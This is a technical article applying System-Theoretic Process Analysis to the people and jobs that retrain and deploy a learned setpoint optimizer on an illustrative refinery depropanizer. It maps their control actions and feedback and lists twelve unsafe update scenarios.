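# Model retraining and deployment as controllers in a process plant's safety control structure

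## The plant, the learned optimizer and the method of analysis

Refineries, gas plants and chemical works process flammable material around the clock, much of it hot and under pressure. Automatic control loops hold each flow, pressure and temperature near a target value, called the setpoint, and operators monitor them from a control room. Some plants have added a learned optimizer, which is software that uses a model trained on plant data to choose setpoints for these loops. Its purpose is economic, to make more product or burn less fuel, but the setpoints it chooses also determine how close the plant runs to its limits.

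Data scientists, engineers and automated jobs retrain the model on newer data and deploy the result, and each new version may run the plant differently. These people and jobs therefore control the plant indirectly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for inadequate control as well as component failure, lets an analyst treat them like any other controller. The analyst can ask which of their updates would be unsafe, what feedback they get from the plant afterwards, and whether the plant's management of change (MOC), the documented review done before a change, catches an unsafe update in time.

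### From the equipment to the setpoints

The example plant is a depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons such as butane. Feed enters partway up a tall vessel fitted with trays. A reboiler at the bottom boils part of the liquid, and the vapor becomes richer in propane as it rises through the liquid on each tray. A condenser at the top condenses the vapor back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes heavier molecules out of the rising vapor. More reflux gives purer propane but requires more steam in the reboiler. The column's pressure depends on whether the condenser can remove vapor as fast as the reboiler makes it.

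Instruments on the column send their readings to the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's regulatory control system. In each control loop, the DCS compares a reading with its setpoint and moves a valve to close the gap, usually with a standard formula called PID control. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which coordinates several loops at once. The DCS also sounds alarms, which have no effect on the process unless somebody acts on them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*, that Romanian refinery went from more than 2 million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000 after a clean-up, while an industry guideline recommends at most one every 10 minutes in steady operation.

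If nobody acts, or the action fails, the safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over. It is separate from the DCS and trips equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, for instance by shutting off the steam to the reboiler. A relief valve backs up the SIS and opens at a fixed pressure without any software.

The learned optimizer is at the other end of this stack. In *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control*, Buenemann describes the version sold by her employer, Imubit. It writes setpoints to the existing APC or DCS at intervals from one minute to an hour, within limits that plant engineers choose. If an instrument drops out unexpectedly, the controller switches itself off. Imubit says operators can take over at any time.

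Engineers build such a controller in two stages, both offline. They first train a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, on operating history to predict how the unit responds to changes. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to train a controller against that network until it scores well on an economic objective within the constraints. At run time, the controller computes setpoints from current readings using its trained weights, without solving a new optimization problem.

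Retraining changes those weights, so the same readings on the same column can afterwards produce a different setpoint even though the operator's screens, the engineers' limits, the DCS tuning and the SIS settings have not changed. "Model update" is a wider term that also covers any change to the model's objective, inputs or limits. Some ordinary adjustments can look like a retrain from the control room. Buenemann mentions automatic corrections to inferentials (estimates of a quality such as purity, computed from other measurements) when laboratory results arrive, and new product prices, which the controller may pick up as they happen. Either can shift the setpoints without changing the trained weights.

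### An illustrative depropanizer

The worked calculations use an invented column, and all its figures are illustrative. Its optimizer writes two setpoints, reflux flow and top pressure, every 5 minutes, which makes 12 writes an hour and 12 × 24 × 7 = 2,016 a week. The update team is the data scientists and engineers who decide what to retrain and propose for release. Every week they retrain the model on the last 90 days of data. The column has a high-pressure alarm about once every 30 days.

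| Top pressure (bar gauge) | What it marks in the illustrative column |
|---|---|
| 15.0 to 16.8 | Permitted band for the optimizer's pressure setpoint |
| 16.0 | Normal operation |
| 17.5 | High-pressure alarm |
| 18.5 | SIS trip |
| 20.0 | Relief valve opens |

(Bar gauge is pressure above that of the surrounding atmosphere.)

The band limits the setpoint, not the pressure itself. On a hot afternoon, when the condenser is already at full capacity, the setpoint may be a permissible 16.8 bar while the column climbs past 17.5, because the DCS has no more cooling available. Risk can also vary considerably within the band. At the normal setpoint of 16.0 bar, the column has a margin of 1.5 bar before the alarm. A new model version that usually sets 16.8 bar reduces that margin to 0.7 bar while staying within the band.

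Low pressure usually makes propane easier to separate, which saves steam and so scores well on an economic objective. But it also makes the vapor less dense, so the same mass flow moves faster. Vapor that moves too fast holds liquid up on the trays and floods the column. Separation then collapses, and liquid can leave with the vapor at the top. Too much reflux, with the extra boiling it requires, also moves the column toward flooding.

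### Who runs such systems in 2026

Public accounts of AI in process plants mix up several kinds of software, only some of which write to the control system. Closed-loop control software sends its output to the plant with no person in between. Advisory tools show an operator a recommendation or warning. Planning tools are further removed from control and address questions such as which feedstocks to blend.

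Closed-loop control with a learned model is real and has been for some years. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a butadiene column about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, an automation company, took over that job in 2022 and has now done it for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. The controller started in simulation. For six months after that, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Only then did it act alone, inside rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. (It took over valve adjustments, a slightly more direct role than writing setpoints to loops.)

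Yokogawa has since moved to a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned agents directly control acid gas removal there, and claimed 10 to 15% lower use of steam and of amine, the absorbing chemical. These are early figures from the seller, which said that a detailed evaluation was still under way. For refining, PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* reports the vendor's claim of more than 90 closed-loop applications. The illustrative column's 5-minute interval fits this practice, since a vendor's article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes learned agents that generate new setpoints every few minutes.

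It is much harder to establish how often the owners of these systems retrain them. Yokogawa (2023) presented it as a strength that the ENEOS model could stay in use, unchanged, after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. At the other extreme, a diagram of the Imubit system at the refiner Big West, in PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025), lists "continuous model updates" among its parts but gives no frequency. Buenemann says that Imubit's staff monitor each application, propose a retrain when they see operation shift, do most of the work and bring in the site team to review the result. None of these companies reports a weekly cycle, so the illustrative column's schedule is an assumption, and probably a fast one.

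Evonik's system is advisory. The company's Oxeno business, which makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, ran more than a million plant simulations and trained fast models to reproduce them. The models recommend operating conditions at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, and Evonik says the final decision stays with the operator. The company claims about 6% lower steam consumption. Chemical Processing traces that figure to a study by Evonik's own researchers, which compared daily steam use in 1-butene distillation before and after a dashboard was introduced in late 2024. The magazine also reports that Evonik is developing automated transfer of the results to its control systems. That would make the tool closed-loop, perhaps with very little change to the model itself. Honeywell's pilot at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, is also advisory. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots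 control room AI* describes a tool that warned operators an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

Aramco's work with the automation company Emerson uses models for planning, to help choose feedstock blends and forecast margins across its refineries. Emerson lists "automating model updates" among the benefits that Aramco aims to achieve. This is evidence of interest in automatic updating, but it does not show that anyone automatically updates a model that writes setpoints to a running column.

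### The four steps of STPA

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the terms that recur in descriptions of STPA. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is a standard guide to the method, recount how the lander's software shut down the descent engines 40 meters above the surface, even though every part did what its designers had specified. The sensors in the legs had produced a signal when the legs unfolded, and the software interpreted it as touchdown.

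The software was the controller, which makes decisions to reach a goal. Shutting down the engines was a control action, a command that affects the controlled process, here the descent. The signal from the legs was feedback, information from the process. A controller uses feedback to form beliefs about the process and acts on those beliefs. The lander's software held a false belief that the craft was on the ground. STPA uses the word "beliefs" for both people and software, but a program's beliefs are only the stored values and assumptions on which it acts.

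The analysis then runs in four steps.

1. Define its purpose. The analysts name the losses that the stakeholders will not accept, then the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Model the safety control structure, the hierarchy of controllers, control actions and feedback that keeps the system within its safety constraints. Authority runs downward and feedback upward.
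3. Identify unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give an action that safety requires, give one that creates a hazard, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or hold it too long.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

For the illustrative depropanizer the losses are death or injury (L-1), damage to equipment or a release of hydrocarbons (L-2) and lost production (L-3). Two hazards can lead to all of them:

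- H-1: The column pressure is above the safe operating limit [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-2: The column floods [L-1, L-2, L-3].

The safe operating limit in H-1 is the trip setting, 18.5 bar gauge. Neither hazard mentions the optimizer, because Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the state of the whole system, whatever caused it. "The model recommends a bad pressure" would be a cause, and an analyst who starts from it may never look for others.

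An unsafe control action, by contrast, must name its controller and its context, as in "The optimizer raises the pressure setpoint while the condenser is at its cooling limit [H-1]." The context is needed because raising the setpoint is harmless on most days. The team must keep this entry on its list even though the SIS would trip at 18.5, because the method assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work as intended.

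Because of that stance, STPA produces a list of things to prevent without their probabilities, so a plant that must decide where to spend money first will need another way to rank them. Leveson and Thomas also say that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and more, with less effort. They advocate the method, so this is not an independent assessment.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws on control theory to say that any controller, human or automatic, needs an appropriate goal, the ability to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of how it behaves. Thomas traces accidents to failures to meet one or more of these conditions.

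### Three meanings of "process model"

The last item on Thomas's list can confuse a mixed team. STPA calls a controller's beliefs its "process model". A chemical engineer uses the term for equations for material balances, heat and chemical equilibrium, the "traditional scientific process models" that Evonik's article contrasts with AI. Buenemann uses it for a neural network trained on the unit's operating data, which is the meaning a data scientist will expect.

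"Process model" means different things to different specialists. If the minutes of a review say that the process model of the column is out of date, the safety analyst understands that an operator or a program is wrong about what the column is doing, and looks for missing feedback. The chemical engineer wants to refit the simulation to the trays installed last spring, and the data scientist schedules a retrain. All three may be satisfied while the actual problem remains unsolved. It is safer to use "model" only for the trained part of the optimizer, "simulation" for the engineer's equations, and "beliefs" in place of STPA's term "process model".

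The optimizer complicates this a little because it is itself a controller. Its internal model of the column comes partly from the latest readings and partly from relationships stored in its trained weights. Retraining therefore changes some of that model before the optimizer goes back to controlling a live column. The people who retrain it act on their own beliefs about how the new version will behave.

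## Placing the people and jobs that update the model in the control structure

The second step of STPA, drawing the safety control structure, determines whether the rest of the analysis will cover model updates. If an analyst draws only the operator, the optimizer, the DCS and the column, the analyst will find unsafe setpoints and unsafe operator actions in the later steps, but will consider the weekly retrain only as a possible cause of a bad setpoint, if at all. The analysis will not cover when updating the model, or not updating it, is itself unsafe.

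Leveson and Thomas describe drawing the control structure as a sequence of steps. The analyst sets the system boundary, lists the controllers, gives each one responsibilities, names the control actions those responsibilities require, and then works out the feedback. Feedback comes last because it depends on the information each controller needs.

### Boundary, constraints and candidates

Leveson and Thomas recommend a system boundary that includes the parts over which the system's designers have some control. For the depropanizer, those are the column, the DCS, the SIS, the optimizer, the operators and everyone who can alter the model, regardless of employer. The weather and feed composition stay outside, although both affect the pressure. Where a vendor such as Imubit does most of the retraining, the plant has some control over it through the contract and the acceptance of each version,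 so the vendor's staff belong inside the boundary.

The analyst also needs safety constraints to share out among the controllers. Most of them are simply the hazards turned around:

- SC-1: The column pressure must stay at or below the safe operating limit [H-1].
- SC-2: The column must not flood [H-2].
- SC-3: If the pressure exceeds the limit, the plant must detect this and bring the pressure down before the column releases hydrocarbons [H-1].

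Like the hazards, the constraints do not mention any device or piece of software. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who specifies a particular solution at this stage may overlook a better one.

The next step is to list the candidates, and this list tends to be too short. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) offers 12 questions, developed while he was studying flight testing in the US Air Force, for deciding who belongs in a control structure for testing new products. They go well beyond the people who handle the product. They cover who enforces schedule pressure and budgets, who defines the standards and whether they can enforce them, and who may request a delay or a stop when problems arise. At the depropanizer, these questions might bring in a manager who has set a target for how often the team retrains. A "yes" only makes someone a candidate, though.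 One of the questions is whether an accident would affect the person, which is a good reason to consult them but doesn't make them a controller.

### Who counts as a controller

Leveson and Thomas give three signs of control. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. It typically supervises what is below it, monitoring it and stepping in when necessary. It also has authority, so what is below it generally has to comply.

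Being able to trigger a response does not by itself give a person or signal control over the responder. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to start a fan, but the reading is still feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond but has no authority over it. Similarly, a drift alert in an update pipeline reports that recent data no longer resemble the training data. The alert may start a retrain within minutes, but it is still feedback to the person or software that decides to retrain.

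Six candidates at the illustrative column need sorting. The division of work between them is invented, like the column.

**The data scientist** controls the retraining job. They choose the training data and the objective, watch the results of each training run and can stop the job. They have no authority to put a model into service, so a proposal to release a version goes up to the release approver as a request.

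**The scheduled retraining job** is a controller too, although no person takes part in a normal run. STPA describes any controller by its control algorithm, meaning the way it arrives at its actions, and its beliefs. The job's algorithm has three parts:

- The trigger starts a run every Monday at 02:00.
- The training objective is the quantity that training increases, here the value of the product minus the cost of steam, with penalties for breaking constraints.
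- The promotion rule sends a new version onward if its economic score on recent data at least equals that of the running version.

The job relies on 90 days of stored readings and on assumptions in its code, such as that the signal labelled "top pressure" still comes from the same instrument. These play the role of an operator's beliefs about the column, and they can be wrong in the same way. If a fault cut the condenser's capacity nine days ago, 81 of the 90 days of readings come from when the column had more cooling than it has now. The job can be treated as a controller even though people set its goal. Leveson and Thomas treat an aircraft's automatic brake unit as a controller with narrow responsibilities, and people set that unit's goal too.

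**The evaluation gate** is software that runs each new version through a fixed set of simulated cases, including a hot afternoon with the condenser at full capacity. The gate is a controller if a failed case blocks the version, as it does at the illustrative column, because it then has authority over what the job produces. If the result goes into a report that people may read or skip, the gate only supplies feedback. The same code can therefore have different roles at two plants, and its role can also change if somebody is allowed to override it.

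**The release approver** here is a person who can promote a model version into service, freeze the running version or roll back to an earlier one. The approver clearly makes decisions and has authority, but it is less clear that they supervise the column. An approver who reads a test summary on Monday and hears nothing about the column until the next summary is a controller with poor feedback. The analyst should keep the approver in the control structure and record the poor feedback as a finding.

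**The process engineer** sets the limits on the optimizer's setpoints, and changing these limits counts as a model update. An engineer who raises the upper pressure limit to 17.0 bar has therefore updated the model without involving the data scientist, the job, the gate or the approver, and may not think of the change as an update.

**The management of change (MOC) reviewer** decides whether an update may go ahead and on what conditions. The reviewer controls the people who release updates, so the diagram needs no arrow from the reviewer to the optimizer. The reviewer is only an adviser if the verdict arrives after the release or the approver may ignore it.

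### The finished depropanizer structure

With the controllers settled, the analyst divides the constraints among them and asks what each would have to believe, correctly, to do its part.

| Controller | Responsibility | What it needs to have right |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Keep the optimizer's limits suitable for the column as it stands [SC-1, SC-2] | Condenser capacity, condition of the trays, how hard the optimizer presses on its limits |
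| Data scientist | Choose data and an objective that keep the column away from high pressure and flooding [SC-1, SC-2] | Which periods in the data still represent the column, how earlier versions behaved |
| Retraining job | Train each new version on valid data [SC-1, SC-2] | That the stored readings are correct and current |
| Evaluation gate | Block any version that breaks a pressure or flooding limit in a test case [SC-1, SC-2] | That the cases cover the conditions the column will meet |
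| Release approver | Put a version into service only if it suits the column, and withdraw it if it stops doing so [SC-1, SC-2] | Which version is running, how the column behaves under it, what equipment is out of order |
| MOC reviewer | Allow an update only when a hazard review covers it [SC-1, SC-2] | What the update changes, what the last review assumed |

The feedback needed follows from the table's last column. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, the brake unit must release and reapply the brakes during a skid, so it must detect the skid, which requires wheel speeds. Similarly, the release approver must withdraw an unsuitable version, and so must know how the column behaves under that version, which requires a report of pressure and flooding margins since the release. Even a good test score from before the release can't show this.

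The table below gives the whole structure. Each row is one pair of arrows, the control action going down and the feedback coming up.

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC reviewer | Release approver, process engineer | Allow an update, refuse it or attach conditions | Description of the update, test results, reports after release |
| Release approver | Learned optimizer | Promote, freeze or roll back a version | Version in service, pressure and flooding margins under it, times operators switched it off |
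| Release approver | Data scientist | Accept or return a proposed version | The proposal, gate results, known weaknesses |
| Data scientist | Retraining job | Set the trigger, data window, objective and promotion rule | Training results, missing or suspect data |
| Process engineer | Evaluation gate | Set the test cases and pass limits | Failed cases for each version |
| Evaluation gate | Retraining job | Pass or block a new version | The new version, the dates of its training data |
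| Retraining job | New version of the model | Adjust the weights | Training error, economic score |
| Process engineer | Learned optimizer | Set limits on the reflux and pressure setpoints | Setpoints chosen, time spent at each limit |
| Operator | Learned optimizer | Switch on or off | Present setpoints, on/off status |
| Operator | DCS | Enter setpoints, put a loop in manual | Readings, alarms |
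| Learned optimizer | DCS | Write reflux and pressure setpoints | Readings, loop status |
| DCS | Column | Move valves | Flows, pressures, temperatures |
| SIS | Column | Shut off steam to the reboiler | Pressure |

Two more arrows don't connect adjacent rows. The 90 days of readings go straight from the DCS's stored history up to the retraining job, bypassing the people in between, which the method permits. The maintenance department sends notice of equipment changes sideways to the process engineer and the data scientist. This arrow represents information because maintenance has no authority over either of them. In this drawing, the relief valve is part of the column because no controller commands it.

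The process engineer, rather than the data scientist, sets the gate's test cases, because the gate adds little protection if the person who wants a version released can also edit the test it has to pass.

An arrow means that the command or information can be sent, not that it always is or that the receiver obeys, so its label needs care. Leveson and Thomas advise against labels like "Command" and "Status". The equivalents in a software team's drawings are "deploy" and "metrics". "Metrics" could mean the economic score or the pressure margin, and an approver who gets the first may not know about the second.

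The rows list the arrows that the responsibilities require. At an existing plant, the analyst should draw the arrows that actually exist and treat each difference from the rows as a finding.

### What a single box hides

A team can begin by drawing the pipeline as one box labelled "ML pipeline", with "new model" going down to the optimizer and "plant data" coming up. Leveson and Thomas group two or three pilots into one flight crew in their first drawing, and say an analysis can start with a single controller, control action and controlled process. They expect the analyst to add detail later.

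Drawing the people and jobs that update the model as one box can hide missing feedback. Suppose a newly released version usually sets 16.8 bar where the old one set 16.0, and so runs closer to the alarm. By Tuesday the stored readings show the change. The retraining job will use those readings next Monday, but it can't withdraw a version. The process engineer can see the change on a trend display but can't withdraw a version either. The release approver can, but gets only the test summary. In the one-box drawing, the loop looks closed because plant data enters the box and new models leave it. The full structure shows that the approver lacks feedback. Among the flaws that a drawing alone can expose, Leveson and Thomas list controllers without the feedback they need and feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it.

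The single box also loses the process engineer's limits, because few people would think of them as part of a machine-learning pipeline.

A more detailed control structure takes more work to analyze. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, so the analyst has four questions to answer for each arrow from a box. The updaters in the full structure have eight rows, which makes at least 32 questions, and more if the analyst treats promoting, freezing and rolling back separately. I think separating them is necessary because they go wrong in different circumstances.

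A reasonable stopping rule is to split a box whenever two parties inside it have different authority or receive different feedback. Two data scientists who see the same screen and have the same permissions can stay in one box.

### When two parties can promote or freeze

Plants often give more than one person control over the running version of the model, to cover holidays and night shifts. Leveson and Thomas discuss the general case of two controllers acting in parallel on one process. This arrangement is fast because any of several operators can abort an operation without going through a chain of command. But it becomes less clear who is responsible, and each controller makes assumptions about what the other will do.

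Suppose the release approver and the process engineer at the depropanizer can each freeze the model and promote new versions. On Thursday a condenser fan fails, and the process engineer freezes version 41, which usually sets the pressure at 16.0 bar, until the fan is running again. On Monday version 42 passes the gate, and the approver sees a good test summary and a freeze with no reason attached. The approver assumes the freeze is left over from an earlier problem and promotes version 42, which usually sets the pressure at 16.8 bar. The column now has a smaller pressure margin and less cooling. Both people acted within their authority and sensibly, given what each knew.

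The opposite failure, in which neither acts, is easier to miss. Both see that version 42 runs close to the alarm, but each assumes the other will roll it back, so it stays in service.

A strict chain of command, in which only the release approver can change the running version, removes the conflict but makes the plant wait for one person. On the depropanizer, the operator can avoid most of that delay by switching the optimizer off, at any time and without going through anyone above, so there is little need for several people to be able to promote a model. A sensible division would let several people freeze the model, allow only the release approver to lift a freeze, and require every freeze to have a stated reason and a condition for ending it. This still carries some risk, because a frozen model can go out of date as the column changes.

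A plant can also divide authority by accident. If the software promotes a version automatically when the approver has not replied within 48 hours, the retraining job can release models without approval whenever the approver is on holiday.

### Is an update control, or is it design?

A control engineer might object that most of this is design work rather than control. On this view, retraining a model is like rewriting the code of an automatic brake, which is part of designing the brake. An analysis of the running plant should then list bad weights as one cause of bad setpoints and leave the update team's work to the quality procedures for software development.

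Leveson's general control structure for a hazardous industry has one side for development and another for operation, each with its own hierarchy running from government through company management to the work itself. Managers on the development side impose standards and receive test reports, so the people there are controllers as well. Moving the update team to that side changes what they control but keeps them in the analysis. An area called maintenance and evolution links the two sides, sending software revisions to the operating process and receiving problem reports from it.

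Montes considered the link between development and the field too sparse and replaced it with a test stage. In his version, the product moves across together with the control structure, the hazard analysis and the designers' assumptions about how people will use the product. Testers correct these, and users later correct them too.

A new type of aircraft goes through such a transition once, with a professional test organization in between, but the depropanizer's model goes through it 52 times a year. Readings from each version's week in service become training data for the next. The people and jobs that update the model act on the column, observe what it does and act again, so they form a control loop with a period of a week, whatever department they belong to. The objection does hold for the first version, which its designers built before they had any feedback from the optimizer in service.

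Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually do little harm. If an analyst mislabels a control action arrow as feedback, they will still examine what happens when that feedback is late or missing as they search for loss scenarios, and will find the same problem. But an analyst who leaves the update team off the drawing because they consider its work "development" has no arrow to examine, and will probably miss the case in which the column changes and nobody updates the model.

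The objection is right about pace. No plant can run a flight-test program between training a model and releasing it on the same day. The nearest equivalent is shadow running, in which the new version runs on live data without writing setpoints, and a weekly retraining cycle leaves only a few days for it.

### Published analyses that include the updaters

Few published analyses include the people who build the model in the control structure. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched titles and abstracts for work that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and kept 31 of 144 papers. According to their table, 29 of these modelled only the system in operation. The other two, both on autonomous vehicles, also modelled its development. The systems studied include ships, drones, cranes and a smart television, but no process plant.

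Qi and colleagues then proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds two kinds of detail to the control structure diagram. It includes data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the model's developers as controllers at each stage. It also shows the inside of the neural network, layer by layer. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, like the depropanizer's optimizer.

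Their first unsafe control action, an incomplete reward function, transfers directly to a plant. A developer may leave a secondary goal out of the reward function, which is the score that training is meant to increase. At the depropanizer, that would be an economic objective with no penalty for approaching flooding. Other entries are weaker. "Wrong hyperparameter setting", an error in the settings of the training procedure, lacks the context that an unsafe control action needs, so it is hard to derive a requirement from it. Another entry, that a filter inside the network is too large, describes a design feature rather than an action and would fit better in a loss scenario. Analyzing the layers inside the network seems less useful for a plant, because the release approver can act on a version but not on one of its layers.

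The evidence that DeepSTPA is better than STPA is weak. Qi and colleagues compared the two on six attributes and assigned the ratings themselves. They rated plain STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and their own method as doing so "comprehensively", though they rated it as more difficult and time-consuming. But the plain STPA analysis they used was other researchers' study of an emergency brake, which covered only the brake's operation. Analysts who include more controllers in the drawing identify more unsafe control actions, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, and an analyst using plain STPA could include those controllers too.

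In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) placed a model developer in the control structure using the ordinary four steps of STPA. They analyzed a language-processing tool at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, that searched managers' weekly reports for risks common to several customers. They identified 13 control loops. In one, the controller is the model developer, who must meet a required false-alarm rate, sends tuning criteria down and gets training results back. The developer's belief is the false-alarm rate achieved so far. This loop is nearly the same as the one with the depropanizer's data scientist and retraining job. The stakes were far lower, since the losses included missed risks and wasted money, and the account is a set of slides without the full analysis. Still, it shows that STPA needs no extension to treat a developer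 as a controller. The loop's feedback ends at the training results, a weakness that a plant should avoid, although Crombie and Byrne recommend elsewhere that somebody monitor the tool's inputs and results for drift.

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) divide software that alters itself into a managed part, which does the job, and a managing part, which changes how the managed part does it. They argue that most earlier hazard analyses looked for faults in the managed part and assumed that the managing part made its changes correctly. Their diagram splits the managing part into four controllers, one each to monitor, analyze, plan and carry out changes. The four share a store of knowledge, which serves as their common beliefs, and further controllers above them may change their goals.

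At the depropanizer the update pipeline is the managing part. The fit is imperfect, because a self-adaptive system by definition adapts without human help and the depropanizer has a human approver. Even so, Diemert and Weber's four types of adaptation are a good way to sort updates:

- Type 0 does not affect any safety-critical function.
- Type I picks from a fixed set of options, each of which engineers have shown in advance to be safe in all conditions.
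- Type II also picks from a fixed set, but an option is safe only while certain conditions hold.
- Type III uses options that nobody has defined, or can show to be safe, in advance.

A weekly retrain is Type III, since the new weights don't exist until the job has run. Rollback to the reviewed baseline, the last version that passed a full MOC review, is closer to Type II because it is safe only as long as the column still matches what the reviewers assumed. Teams that assume rollback is safe by default are treating it as Type I, which would be correct only if the column never changed. For Type III, Diemert and Weber also ask whether the fail-safe response could come too late or not at all. At the depropanizer, that response is switching off the optimizer, and somebody has to establish what the column does in the minutes afterwards, with the last setpoints still in the DCS.

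Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems. A simple water heater with one hazard produced 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios, and an underwater vehicle with three hazards produced 45 unsafe control actions and 60 loss scenarios. They did all the analyses themselves and left open whether their version finds more than plain STPA. The counts are most useful as a warning about workload, particularly since they wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action and concentrated on the managing part.

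## How a model update, or its absence, can be unsafe

After drawing the control structure, the analyst can look for unsafe control actions, which is the third step of STPA. People and jobs update the depropanizer's model through eight actions.

| Control action | Who takes it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a retrain or skip one | Retraining job, on the data scientist's trigger | The trained weights |
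| Choose the data window | Data scientist | Which past operation the model learns from |
| Change the objective | Data scientist | Which setpoints score well |
| Add or drop an input | Data scientist | Which plant conditions the optimizer can tell apart |
| Alter the setpoint limits | Process engineer | How far the optimizer can move the column |
| Promote a version | Release approver | Which version runs |
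| Freeze the running version | Release approver | Whether a newer version can replace it |
| Roll back | Release approver | Which earlier version returns |

Writing this list reveals that nobody in the control structure sets the model's inputs. Returning to an earlier step is a normal part of STPA, so the analyst adds the inputs to the data scientist's row and continues.

### The four types applied to updates

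Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. They subdivide the second type, in which giving the action causes the hazard. Some actions are unsafe at any size in a given context, and others only because they are too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For example, if damaged trays require the reflux limit to be lowered by 10 tonnes an hour and the engineer lowers it by only 2, the change is in the right direction but too small to be safe.

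The fourth type, stopping too soon or continuing too long, applies only to actions that last. A freeze qualifies because it lasts until somebody lifts it, but a promotion does not, because it is over in a moment even though the promoted version may run for months. If that version runs for too long, the analyst records the fault under a different action, rollback, which the approver either omitted or did too late.

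The first type, not providing an action, is easy to overlook here because a release log doesn't record updates that didn't happen.

### Twelve entries for the depropanizer

| No. | Controller | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Retraining job | Does not start a retrain | Fouling has cut the condenser's capacity since the last one | H-1 |
| U2 | Data scientist | Keeps the 90-day window too long | Most of its readings come from before a condenser fault | H-1 |
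| U3 | Data scientist | Removes the flooding penalty from the objective | The propane price makes high reflux profitable | H-2 |
| U4 | Data scientist | Drops air temperature from the inputs | The condenser runs out of capacity on hot days | H-1 |
| U5 | Process engineer | Raises the upper pressure limit to 17.0 bar | The condenser reaches full capacity most afternoons | H-1 |
| U6 | Process engineer | Does not lower the reflux limit | Damaged trays make the column flood earlier | H-2 |
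| U7 | Release approver | Promotes a version trained on 90 cool days | Hot weather arrives while it is in service | H-1 |
| U8 | Release approver | Promotes a version too early | The DCS does not yet have the renamed air-temperature tag that the version reads | H-1 |
| U9 | Release approver | Promotes a version during startup | The optimizer is on and the column has not reached steady operation | H-1, H-2 |
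| U10 | Release approver | Withholds a version that passed the gate | The running version sets too much reflux for the present feed | H-2 |
| U11 | Release approver | Keeps a freeze on too long | The frozen version has no hot-weather data and summer has begun | H-1 |
| U12 | Release approver | Rolls back to the reviewed baseline | A condenser fan has failed since that review | H-1 |

(A tag is the name under which the DCS stores a signal.)

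Each context is a fact about the plant or the model. "The approver wrongly thinks the tag exists" would be a poor context for U8, because a mistaken belief is one possible cause and belongs in the loss scenarios. "Promotes a version, resulting in high pressure" would be worse, because it gives the outcome without the circumstances the analyst needs to write a requirement.

The next table pairs each of the eight actions with each of the four types. It shows where the twelve entries fall and gives a candidate for most of the other cells.

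| Action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a retrain | U1 | On readings from a faulty transmitter | Before the column settles after a repair | Run ends before the training error levels off |
| Choose the window | Old window stays after new trays | Window has no high-reflux operation | Window changes after the run begins | U2 |
| Change the objective | No flooding penalty although the trays are fouling | U3 | New objective precedes the limits it needs | One week's special objective stays on |
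| Add or drop an input | Failed analyzer stays on the list | U4 | DCS signal disappears before the model stops using it | Stand-in signal stays after the repair |
| Alter limits | U6 | U5 | Wider limits precede the new fan | Limit relaxed for a test stays relaxed |
| Promote | U10 | U7 | U8, U9 | Not applicable |
| Freeze | No freeze when a fan fails | Freeze holds a version already near flooding | Freeze comes after Monday's promotion | U11 |
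| Roll back | Unsuitable version stays | U12 | Old version returns before its input tags do | Not applicable |

U9 applies only when the optimizer is on, because otherwise the new version can't write setpoints until an operator switches the optimizer on. When it is on, the new version acts on pressures and flows that hardly occur in 90 days of steady running, while operators are adjusting the same column by hand. U10 is included because caution can also be unsafe. An approver who distrusts every new version leaves the old one running, and the feed may have changed in the meantime.

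A simulation supports U2 and U4. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) optimized a simulated unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide. Their optimizer used a neural network that they could retrain on plant data. The network had no input for feed composition, so it could not distinguish one feed from another. When carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, methane purity at the existing operating point fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. After they retrained the network on 43 new samples, the optimizer found a new operating point with 90.3% purity.

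In another run, the material that absorbs the carbon dioxide steadily lost capacity. Retraining on samples covering the range of future wear led to operation that violated a constraint, while using samples from the fully worn state kept purity above 92.4% once the plant had settled. The safety of the retrain therefore depended on the choice of data, and making the better choice required knowing in advance how far the wear would go, which operators of a real plant rarely know.

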